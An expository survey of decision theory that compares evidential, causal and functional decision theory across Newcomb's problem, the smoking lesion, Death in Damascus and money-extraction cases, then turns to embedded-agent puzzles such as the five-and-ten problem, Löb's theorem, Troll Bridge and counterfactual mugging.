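- Functional decision theory (FDT) uses P(o | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the function that the agent computes when she decides.

Fusco (2023) sets the causal and evidential formulas side by side, and they differ only in the probability they use.

The do operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. To calculate do(a), the agent sets her act to a, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates only what lies downstream. In Newcomb's problem, her disposition influences both her act and the prediction. Deleting the arrow from her disposition to her act doesn't change the prediction, so the box is as likely to be full as before. An agent who follows FDT instead intervenes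 on the output of her decision function. The predictor has modelled that function, so his prediction is downstream of its output and changes with it.

| | Lottery for one box | Lottery for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99: 1,000,000; 0.01: 0 | 0.01: 1,001,000; 0.99: 1,000 |
| CDT | p: 1,000,000; 1 − p: 0 | p: 1,001,000; 1 − p: 1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99: 1,000,000; 0.01: 0 | 0.01: 1,001,000; 0.99: 1,000 |

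*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the comparison more exact by adding variables for the mechanisms that determine the ordinary variables, including the rule by which the agent decides. Each of the three theories is then a different operation on the same kind of graph. They give the same answer whenever the agent's act causes everything that is correlated with it, which is roughly true of a typical house sale.

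They also recommend different acts in some cases with no predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box. Under CDT the agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Under EDT she cooperates, because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin will too. FDT also recommends cooperating, on the grounds that both twins compute the same function, so its output determines both choices.

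### The smoking lesion

So far FDT has agreed with EDT. The usual case for separating them is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

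Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 0.01 conditional on smoking and 0.99 conditional on refraining. These are the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT assigns 990,000 to refraining and 11,000 to smoking, and recommends refraining. This seems foolish, because giving up cigarettes won't remove a lesion. CDT recommends smoking. So does FDT, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning and the cancer doesn't depend on her decision function's output.

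Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. They argue that the lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's desires, and that she can notice a desire, the "tickle", before she acts on it. Once she has noticed it, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion. Suppose her craving makes it 0.9 likely that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. Refraining is worth 108,000 and smoking 109,000, so according to EDT she should smoke.

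The defence can also make EDT recommend two-boxing. If the predictor relied only on an inclination that the agent has already detected in herself, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT recommends one-boxing only if her choice is still evidence about the prediction after she introspects, for instance because the predictor picked up something she can't detect. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on how well the agent knows herself, as well as on how well the predictor knows her.

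| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refrain, or smoke if the tickle defence applies |
| CDT | two boxes | defect | smoke |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to argue for FDT, but they also call the example badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It requires an agent who doesn't know what she wants and a population that doesn't decide by EDT. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation. The example is therefore weaker evidence against EDT than readers might expect given how famous it is.

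### What depends on a decision function?

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because one could have been a different colour without the other changing. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the displays subjunctive dependence, and they think a good predictor is related to the agent in the same way. In their view, an agent who imagines two-boxing should imagine her decision function giving a different output, and therefore a predictor who leaves the box empty. She can do this without believing that her choice causes anything in the past.

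They support the distinction between predictors and lesions by considering two offers to commit in advance. An agent who follows CDT would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made his prediction, because this would make the million more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this would not protect her from cancer. The cases do differ, but a causal decision theorist can say that the early commitment is valuable because it causes the prediction, and that a choice made in front of the boxes comes too late to affect it.

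FDT is harder to apply than CDT because it requires a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as perhaps FDT's largest open problem, and it matters even in simple cases. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time because he knows the agent's home town, and people from some towns nearly always one-box. He has not modelled her reasoning, so FDT would presumably treat him like the lesion. If he also uses a rough guess at how she thinks, FDT does not determine how much his prediction should change when she supposes a different output.

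Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He mainly objects that the paper doesn't explain how to calculate probabilities on the supposition it relies on. The function has only one output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and there is no accepted way to do that. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, such as the function's recommendations in other problems. If those change too, the agent may choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who one-boxes, which is an ordinary proposition that could be true or false.

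He also gives a case in which FDT appears to do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. Since he would much rather exist, FDT tells him to have children and be miserable. A defender of FDT could accept this, because the father is in the same position as the twin in the prisoner's dilemma. She could also deny that two people's decisions about children are ever similar enough to depend on one function. Choosing between these replies requires the missing account of subjunctive dependence. FDT's advice to take one box even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million is also disputed. Whether that advice is right depends on whether the agent should evaluate her choice from before or after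 she sees what the boxes contain.

### Is the story incomplete?

Perhaps the two arguments about Newcomb's problem conflict only because the story leaves something out. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the arguments assume different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. Probability theory allows their joint distribution to be factored in two ways:

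P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y) = P(y | g) · P(g).

The argument for one-boxing uses the first product. The agent controls P(y), the probability of each choice, and the predictor controls P(g | y), which measures how reliably his prediction matches her choice. The argument for two-boxing uses the second product. The predictor controls P(g), and the agent controls P(y | g), which she must set to the same value for both predictions because she doesn't know which one he made.

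Wolpert and Benford prove that the players cannot have all these powers at once. For example, if the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction, no predictor can match her choice every time. In general, if the predictor beats chance by the same margin for each choice, her choice can be independent of his prediction only if she makes it with certainty. They conclude that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game the agent is playing, and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

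Accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games are compatible, but it still matters within the game that favours one-boxing, where one-boxing becomes the better choice once accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The proof also leaves out the agent who is certain of her choice. If she is certain to one-box, and the million is there with probability 0.99, both products describe the same distribution. When she considers taking both boxes instead, she has to decide whether to hold fixed the predictor's reliability or the probability that the box is full. EDT and CDT disagree about which to hold fixed, and Wolpert and Benford locate that disagreement precisely but don't resolve it. A causal decision theorist will add that the story does specify the game, because the prediction is made before the choice.

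One-boxers point out that they usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that every one-boxer passes up $1,000. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. Sjölander proposes using structural equations, each of which gives a variable as a function of its causes and a random term, and then measures a theory by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it.

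Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Assuming that people's models of the situation are correct and that EDT leads them to one-box, CDT's average minus EDT's is

x − zΔ,

so CDT does better exactly when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching people a different theory won't change his predictions. Then Δ is 0 and CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. If he reads their brain activity and is right 99% of the time under either theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT comes out $979,000 ahead.

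This clarifies the problem, because we can't tell which kind of predictor he is from his record of success alone. But the measure assumes that someone changes people's decision theory early enough to affect the prediction. A two-boxer can agree that schools should teach EDT to children who will later meet a brain-reading predictor, and still think that an adult standing in front of the boxes should take both.

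### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT ranks the options the same way whatever the agent thinks is in the box. In other cases the ranking depends on her beliefs about the prediction, which change as she makes up her mind. In the best-known example, published by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Suppose Death's predictions are right 99% of the time.

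Under EDT, his chance of surviving is 0.01 in either city, so he has no reason to prefer one. Under CDT, his chance of surviving in Damascus is the probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo. If he is 80% sure that he will leave, this is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, so he should stay. But as he becomes convinced that he will stay, he also becomes convinced that Death is in Damascus, and then he should leave, so CDT gives him a reason to reverse either decision.

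Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that an agent should make only ratifiable choices. In CDT's terms, a choice is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent is sure she will make it. Two-boxing passes this test, but one-boxing fails because an agent who is sure she will one-box thinks the million is probably there and that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more. In Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable.

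In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the man stops shifting probability between the cities when he gives each 1/2, and each then seems to offer an even chance of survival. That figure is right if Death can foresee only that he will end up undecided. If Death can also foresee which city he will finally go to, the man's chance of survival is still 0.01.

Arif Ahmed's 2014 version adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose the city. Death can predict whether the man will use the coin, but not how it will land. CDT never recommends paying because, by its calculation, at least one city gives the man a 1/2 or better chance of survival without the fee, whatever he believes about where Death will be. EDT recommends paying because his chance of survival is 1/2 if he uses the coin and 0.01 if he chooses the city himself. CDT's lotteries look wrong here, since the man can be confident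 that he won't get an even chance by choosing for himself.

Deliberation can also have several resting points. In another of Ahmed's examples, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor, who is almost always right, expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

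| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | 175 | −25 |

Once she has chosen her boxes, she will bet "accurate". Knowing this, she can stably decide to one-box and expect $125, stably decide to two-box and expect $25, or remain undecided and expect $75. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* favours a version of CDT that picks the best of these equilibria, so it recommends one-boxing here. But taking one box and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking two and betting "inaccurate", whatever the prediction was. Schwarz replies that the agent never faces a choice between those two combinations. When she chooses her boxes, she does not yet control the bet, so she has to treat it like another person's act. The lottery for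 her first choice therefore depends on which of her own acts she counts as under her control.

### Buying boxes at a loss

Two-boxers can say that Newcomb's problem merely offers them worse opportunities. That defence is less persuasive if an agent who follows CDT hands over money when he could walk away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

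Whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. Under EDT, he should therefore buy nothing. To apply CDT, let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted each box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, the expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so he should buy it. Once he has paid, he will believe, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

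The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier step. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. *Frustration and Delay* gives a related case in which CDT requires an agent to turn down a free $1,000, even though accepting it would only delay her choice between two boxes by five minutes.

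The seller needs very little skill at prediction, so the example still works if causal decision theorists deny that anyone could predict the buyer this well. If she is right with probability 0.55, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer will still value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he takes will contain about $0.95 on average. People are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

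He might toss a coin, but CDT never strictly prefers this, because a coin toss between two boxes can't be worth more than the better box. The seller can also punish it by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss one. Ratification doesn't help him choose either, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he is sure that he will buy nothing, he thinks both boxes are probably full, so he would rather buy one. If he is sure that he will buy a particular box, he would rather have the other. Committing to a whole plan on Monday would save the $0.20 but wouldn't change what CDT recommends in the version with a single choice.

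Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the argument uses the wrong beliefs. It evaluates the boxes by the buyer's probabilities before he deliberates, whereas he should choose only what looks best at the moment of choice. By then he expects the box he is about to buy to be empty, so buying it is never rational and he should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of finding $3 and makes $0.50 on average, which is better than EDT's zero.

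This answers the charge against CDT for agents who are partly unpredictable. If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively still the better choice, but he would understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice here. A program whose source code the seller has read is in this position and still has to act.

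Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair. The buyer could keep a set of probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both purchases then have a negative value, so he buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 under every distribution. This repair keeps the central commitment of CDT but replaces expected utility theory with a rival that allows imprecise probabilities.

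## How can an agent evaluate an act it can prove it will not take?

A seller who has read the source code of a buyer that is a program can work out what the buyer will do, but the buyer could read the same code and work it out too. An agent that knows its own program and has time to reason may discover which act it will take. It then has to compare that act with others it knows it won't take. The simplest example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Nobody is predicting its choice, and it knows what both bills are worth. It should obviously take the $10, but writing a general decision procedure that does so is surprisingly hard.

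Conditional probability is undefined for an act that the agent is certain it will not take. The probability of an outcome o given an act a is P(o & a) / P(a). If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, taking the $5 has probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0. EDT therefore assigns no lottery to taking the $5. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent takes. CDT avoids the division by supposing that something sets the act from outside, but it needs a model in which the act is a single variable, and an accurate description of an embedded agent contains only transistors or neurons.

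### How an agent proves its way to $5

The agent could use logic instead of probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs. The universe, U(), runs the agent and returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent, A(), searches for a proof of any sentence of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and the arrow means "if … then". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Both programs can refer to each other's code and their own, and the proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

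Since the $10 is worth more, one would expect the agent to find no such proof and return 10. But if it searches for long enough, it returns 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

People who trust PA accept □P → P for every P, since they think whatever PA proves is true. According to the theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it proves anyway.

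The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. If PA proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and from these two facts it proves P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → □P. If PA also proves □P → P, then it proves □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. It therefore proves □S as well, and hence P.

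In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds this proof, or another in which x is greater than y, and returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
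5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent does take the $5, so any sentence that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true, whatever follows. The agent's mistake is to treat such a sentence as a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if things were different. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious counterfactual. Searching longer for proofs doesn't help, because the agent finds the bad proof only if it searches long enough. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent could discover that the $10 is worth having only by taking it.

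Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove certain statements about each other. If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, the theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns that someone could exploit such a system by giving it a risky claim that becomes true if the system endorses it.

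Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief from which Löb's theorem does not follow. This would block step 6. But an agent that learned in some other way that it would take the $5 could still use step 4 to derive any claim about what would happen if it took the $10.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each bill yields and then take the better bill. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the universe program is so simple that the correct proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder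 to predict. If someone replaces U() with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof will be spurious.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the agent's choice depends on the order in which it tries possible payoffs. For each act, the agent tries the payoffs in a fixed order that it knows, and records the first one that PA proves the act would yield. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then record 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, and wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

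Now suppose the agent tries a payoff of 10 first for both bills and breaks ties in favour of the $10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record a payoff of 10 for that bill and take it. The proof would no longer make itself true, so the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the best possible payoff for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best result. The method works because a proof that the agent won't do something would lead the agent to do it.

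### Doing the opposite of what it has proved

An agent can also follow such a rule explicitly. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev presents one that he developed with Vladimir Nesov and calls "playing chicken with the universe". The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves any given sentence. It first checks whether PA proves that it won't take some act, and if so, it takes that act. With two acts, this means doing the opposite of whatever PA proves it will do. If PA proves no such thing, the agent looks for a proof of what each act yields and takes the act with the best result.

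In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. This cannot happen as long as PA proves only truths, so the agent compares 10 with 5 and takes the $10. A similar argument shows that the agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's program.

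If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat, because it never finds a proof that it won't do something. But the method works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying and adds that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. It is also unclear how to adapt the rule to probabilities. If an agent immediately takes any act to which it assigns probability zero, it may instead assign the act an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

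### Cosmic rays and security guards

Real agents are never quite sure what they will do, since even an AI that knows its source code perfectly can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every act therefore has some chance of happening, so the agent can condition on any act without dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof for that case.

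Conditioning on an act that has only a small probability can also give the wrong value for that act. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path at a fork and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. For a working agent, the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, but a damaged agent that goes right gets −100. Given that the agent goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so the right path seems to be worth about −100. This conditional expectation is well defined, but it reflects the value of going right for a damaged agent. The agent therefore goes left, which makes it true that only damage would send it right. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the case, an agent that found itself taking the best act would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

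The agent could instead try each act at random with a small probability, called epsilon. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what the $10 bill is worth. Otherwise it may never find out, because, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* puts it, "untaken actions are not observable". The essay shows that the problem persists even for an agent that uses logical induction, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a kind of stock market for mathematical sentences. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its other choices.

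Exploration teaches the agent what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals once at random, the interviewer may fail to predict it or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if it starts to steal whenever that looks profitable, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it.

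Exploration can also be dangerous. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

### Troll Bridge

These repairs can create a new problem. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. But if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10.

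In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It chooses the act with the highest conditional expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. To avoid dividing by zero, it also follows a form of Slepnev's rule, under which it immediately takes any act that it gives a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule, which would mean that its beliefs about itself had gone badly wrong. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of this, crossing should be worth about 9.99998. But the agent can reason as follows:

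1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose I also cross.
3. I can't have crossed because it looked better, since I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. I must have crossed because I gave crossing a probability of zero.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

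The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, and however confident it was in its own logic, because it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain. The essay compares this with the smoking lesion problem, since the agent avoids crossing only because crossing would be a symptom of something wrong with it.

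Random exploration leads to the same problem if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the proof and stop crossing. An ordinary learning program that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it starts optimistic enough, it will cross, find that nothing bad happens, and keep crossing.

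One reader of the essay thought the agent's reasoning was sane. In an earlier version, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the bridge blows up. The reply was that someone considering a chess move shouldn't start by assuming that she would have to be insane to make it. She might then avoid a good move just because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because she avoids it.

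This reply is persuasive for the probabilistic agent, which gives up an almost certain gain. It is less persuasive for the agent that acts only on proofs, since that agent cannot prove the bridge is safe. The essay concludes that an agent needs something like Slepnev's rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes another kind of bad proof possible.

### Two accounts of impossible suppositions

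All these agents have to suppose that a program returns something other than what it returns, which is logically impossible. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from an impossibility counterpossibles. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, explains that on the orthodox account, all of them are true. On that account, it is true both that if whales were fish, they would behave differently, and that if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do. An agent that has proved it will take the $5 can't use this account, because it would be true both that taking the $10 would yield 10 and that taking it would yield nothing.

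Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares two better ways to evaluate an act the agent can prove it will not take. One uses the kind of graph that FDT needs, with a variable for the output of the agent's algorithm. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins' acts depend on this variable. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that every formulation of FDT its authors know of requires supposing something logically impossible.

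The first difficulty is building the graph. The agent has to recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm, even if the code is in another programming language or deliberately disguised. An opponent might also copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so finding exact copies isn't enough. The second difficulty, which FDT faces with imperfect predictors, is deciding what else changes along with the algorithm's output. It arises even for an algorithm that tends to agree with the agent's but never refers to it.

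The other approach uses proofs instead of a graph. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks whether PA proves that some act leads to it, and it takes the first such act it finds. Suppose its twin runs the same program, and the agent gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. No proof shows that either act yields 3, because the twins always act alike. PA does prove that cooperating yields 2, so the agent cooperates. The agent doesn't have to find its twin in the environment first, because the proof that cooperating yields 2 already shows that the twin cooperates if the agent does.

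This method needs a halting oracle, and it works only if PA can prove what an act leads to, which rules out environments with real randomness. It can also fail when evaluating another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, when High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, it gets 3. If the method checks Med before High, it will wrongly select Med as the best option. An agent using the method on its own options avoids this mistake because it tries the best outcome first, as in Benson-Tilsen's successful search. But a correct theory of what would happen should also work for other agents.

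*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that the proof method lacks a way to block inferences from an act back to its cause. In its example, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while act 2 always yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds a PA proof that act 1 yields 10. However, PA proves that act 1 yields 0. The proof starts from the assumption that the agent takes act 1. The agent's search must then have succeeded, which implies that PA is inconsistent. In a causal graph, the agent would block this backward inference by deleting the arrow into the act, but there is no good equivalent for proofs.

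The same example counts against trusting whichever proof is shortest. If the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, the proof that act 1 yields 0 is short, while every proof that act 1 yields 10 is longer than the limit.

### Is there a right answer from the inside?

Anyone reading about the five-and-ten problem can see that taking the $10 is better. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this may be because the reader is outside the problem. Its description already separates the agent from the rest of the world, so the reader can imagine different agents in that position and ask which would get the most money. The agent inside the problem can't observe how the world depends on it in this way, so perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals for it to find.

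Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could imitate the reader. It could ask what the universe would pay to an arbitrary program that takes the $10, instead of asking what follows if it takes the $10 itself. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. But Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, and this method ignores such copies. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, replacing one twin with a different program doesn't change the other twin, so the agent would defect.

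Demski and Garrabrant reply that even if counterfactuals are subjective, intelligent agents do something to make decisions, and nobody has explained what it is. A person who knows she will take the $10 may have strange ideas about what would be true if she took the $5, for instance that she would have to be blind. These ideas do her no harm, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can have equally strange ideas about taking the $10 and be unable to discover that it should. Demski and Garrabrant think the example matters because it reveals a confusion about what the consequences of an act are, not because future machines might pick up the wrong bill. The problem arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum.

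*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that counterfactuals are subjective and looks for rules they must obey, as probabilities do. Demski argues that what an agent expects from an act should equal its conditional expectation, because otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he thinks the agent should not calculate either expectation from the other. Suppose it expects 10 from crossing the troll's bridge. In step 3 of the argument, a proof that crossing yields −10 would lower its conditional expectation, but the expectation it uses to choose could still be 10. It might then have crossed because crossing looked good, in which case the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument fails at this step, so the agent never proves that crossing is bad, and both expectations stay at 10. This approach is promising, but Demski had not yet found a procedure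 that would give an agent such expectations.

Two papers from 2025 study learning agents that treat their own acts as part of the world they predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyzes a version of AIXI that predicts its acts and observations together. The paper treats the acts as if an adversary had chosen them, because useful guarantees about them are hard to find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a definite answer for acts to which the agent's policy gives probability zero, where conditioning would give 0/0. An agent considering such an act infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. With this rule, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the agent is still treating its act as evidence about what kind of world it is in, like the agent at the fork that took going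 right as a sign of damage.

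## Should a choice be evaluated before or after the evidence arrives?

The buyer's envelope was sealed, so the seller had to answer without knowing his offer. Suppose he lets her open it first. He wrote 320 if he predicted that she would accept on reading that figure, and 290 if he predicted that she would hold out for more. His prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right whichever she would do. She opens the envelope and reads 320. She would get 320 by accepting and 325 by waiting, because she can still negotiate the offer up by 5. CDT and EDT favored different choices when the envelope was sealed, but waiting is now better under both, because she can see the figure and her answer is no longer evidence about it.

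The calculation comes out differently if she does it before the buyer writes anything. If she would accept 320 but negotiate over 290, she will get 0.9 × 320 + 0.1 × 295 = 317.5 on average. If she would negotiate over either offer, she will get 0.1 × 325 + 0.9 × 295 = 298. Being willing to accept 320 is worth 19.5 to her in advance, although accepting costs her 5 whenever she does it. Her utilities and her view of how the buyer works are the same before and after she reads the offer. But afterwards she evaluates a single answer, while beforehand she evaluates a policy, which is a function that assigns an action to every observation she might make.

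### Two bargains that look bad afterwards

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the two standpoints differ more. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

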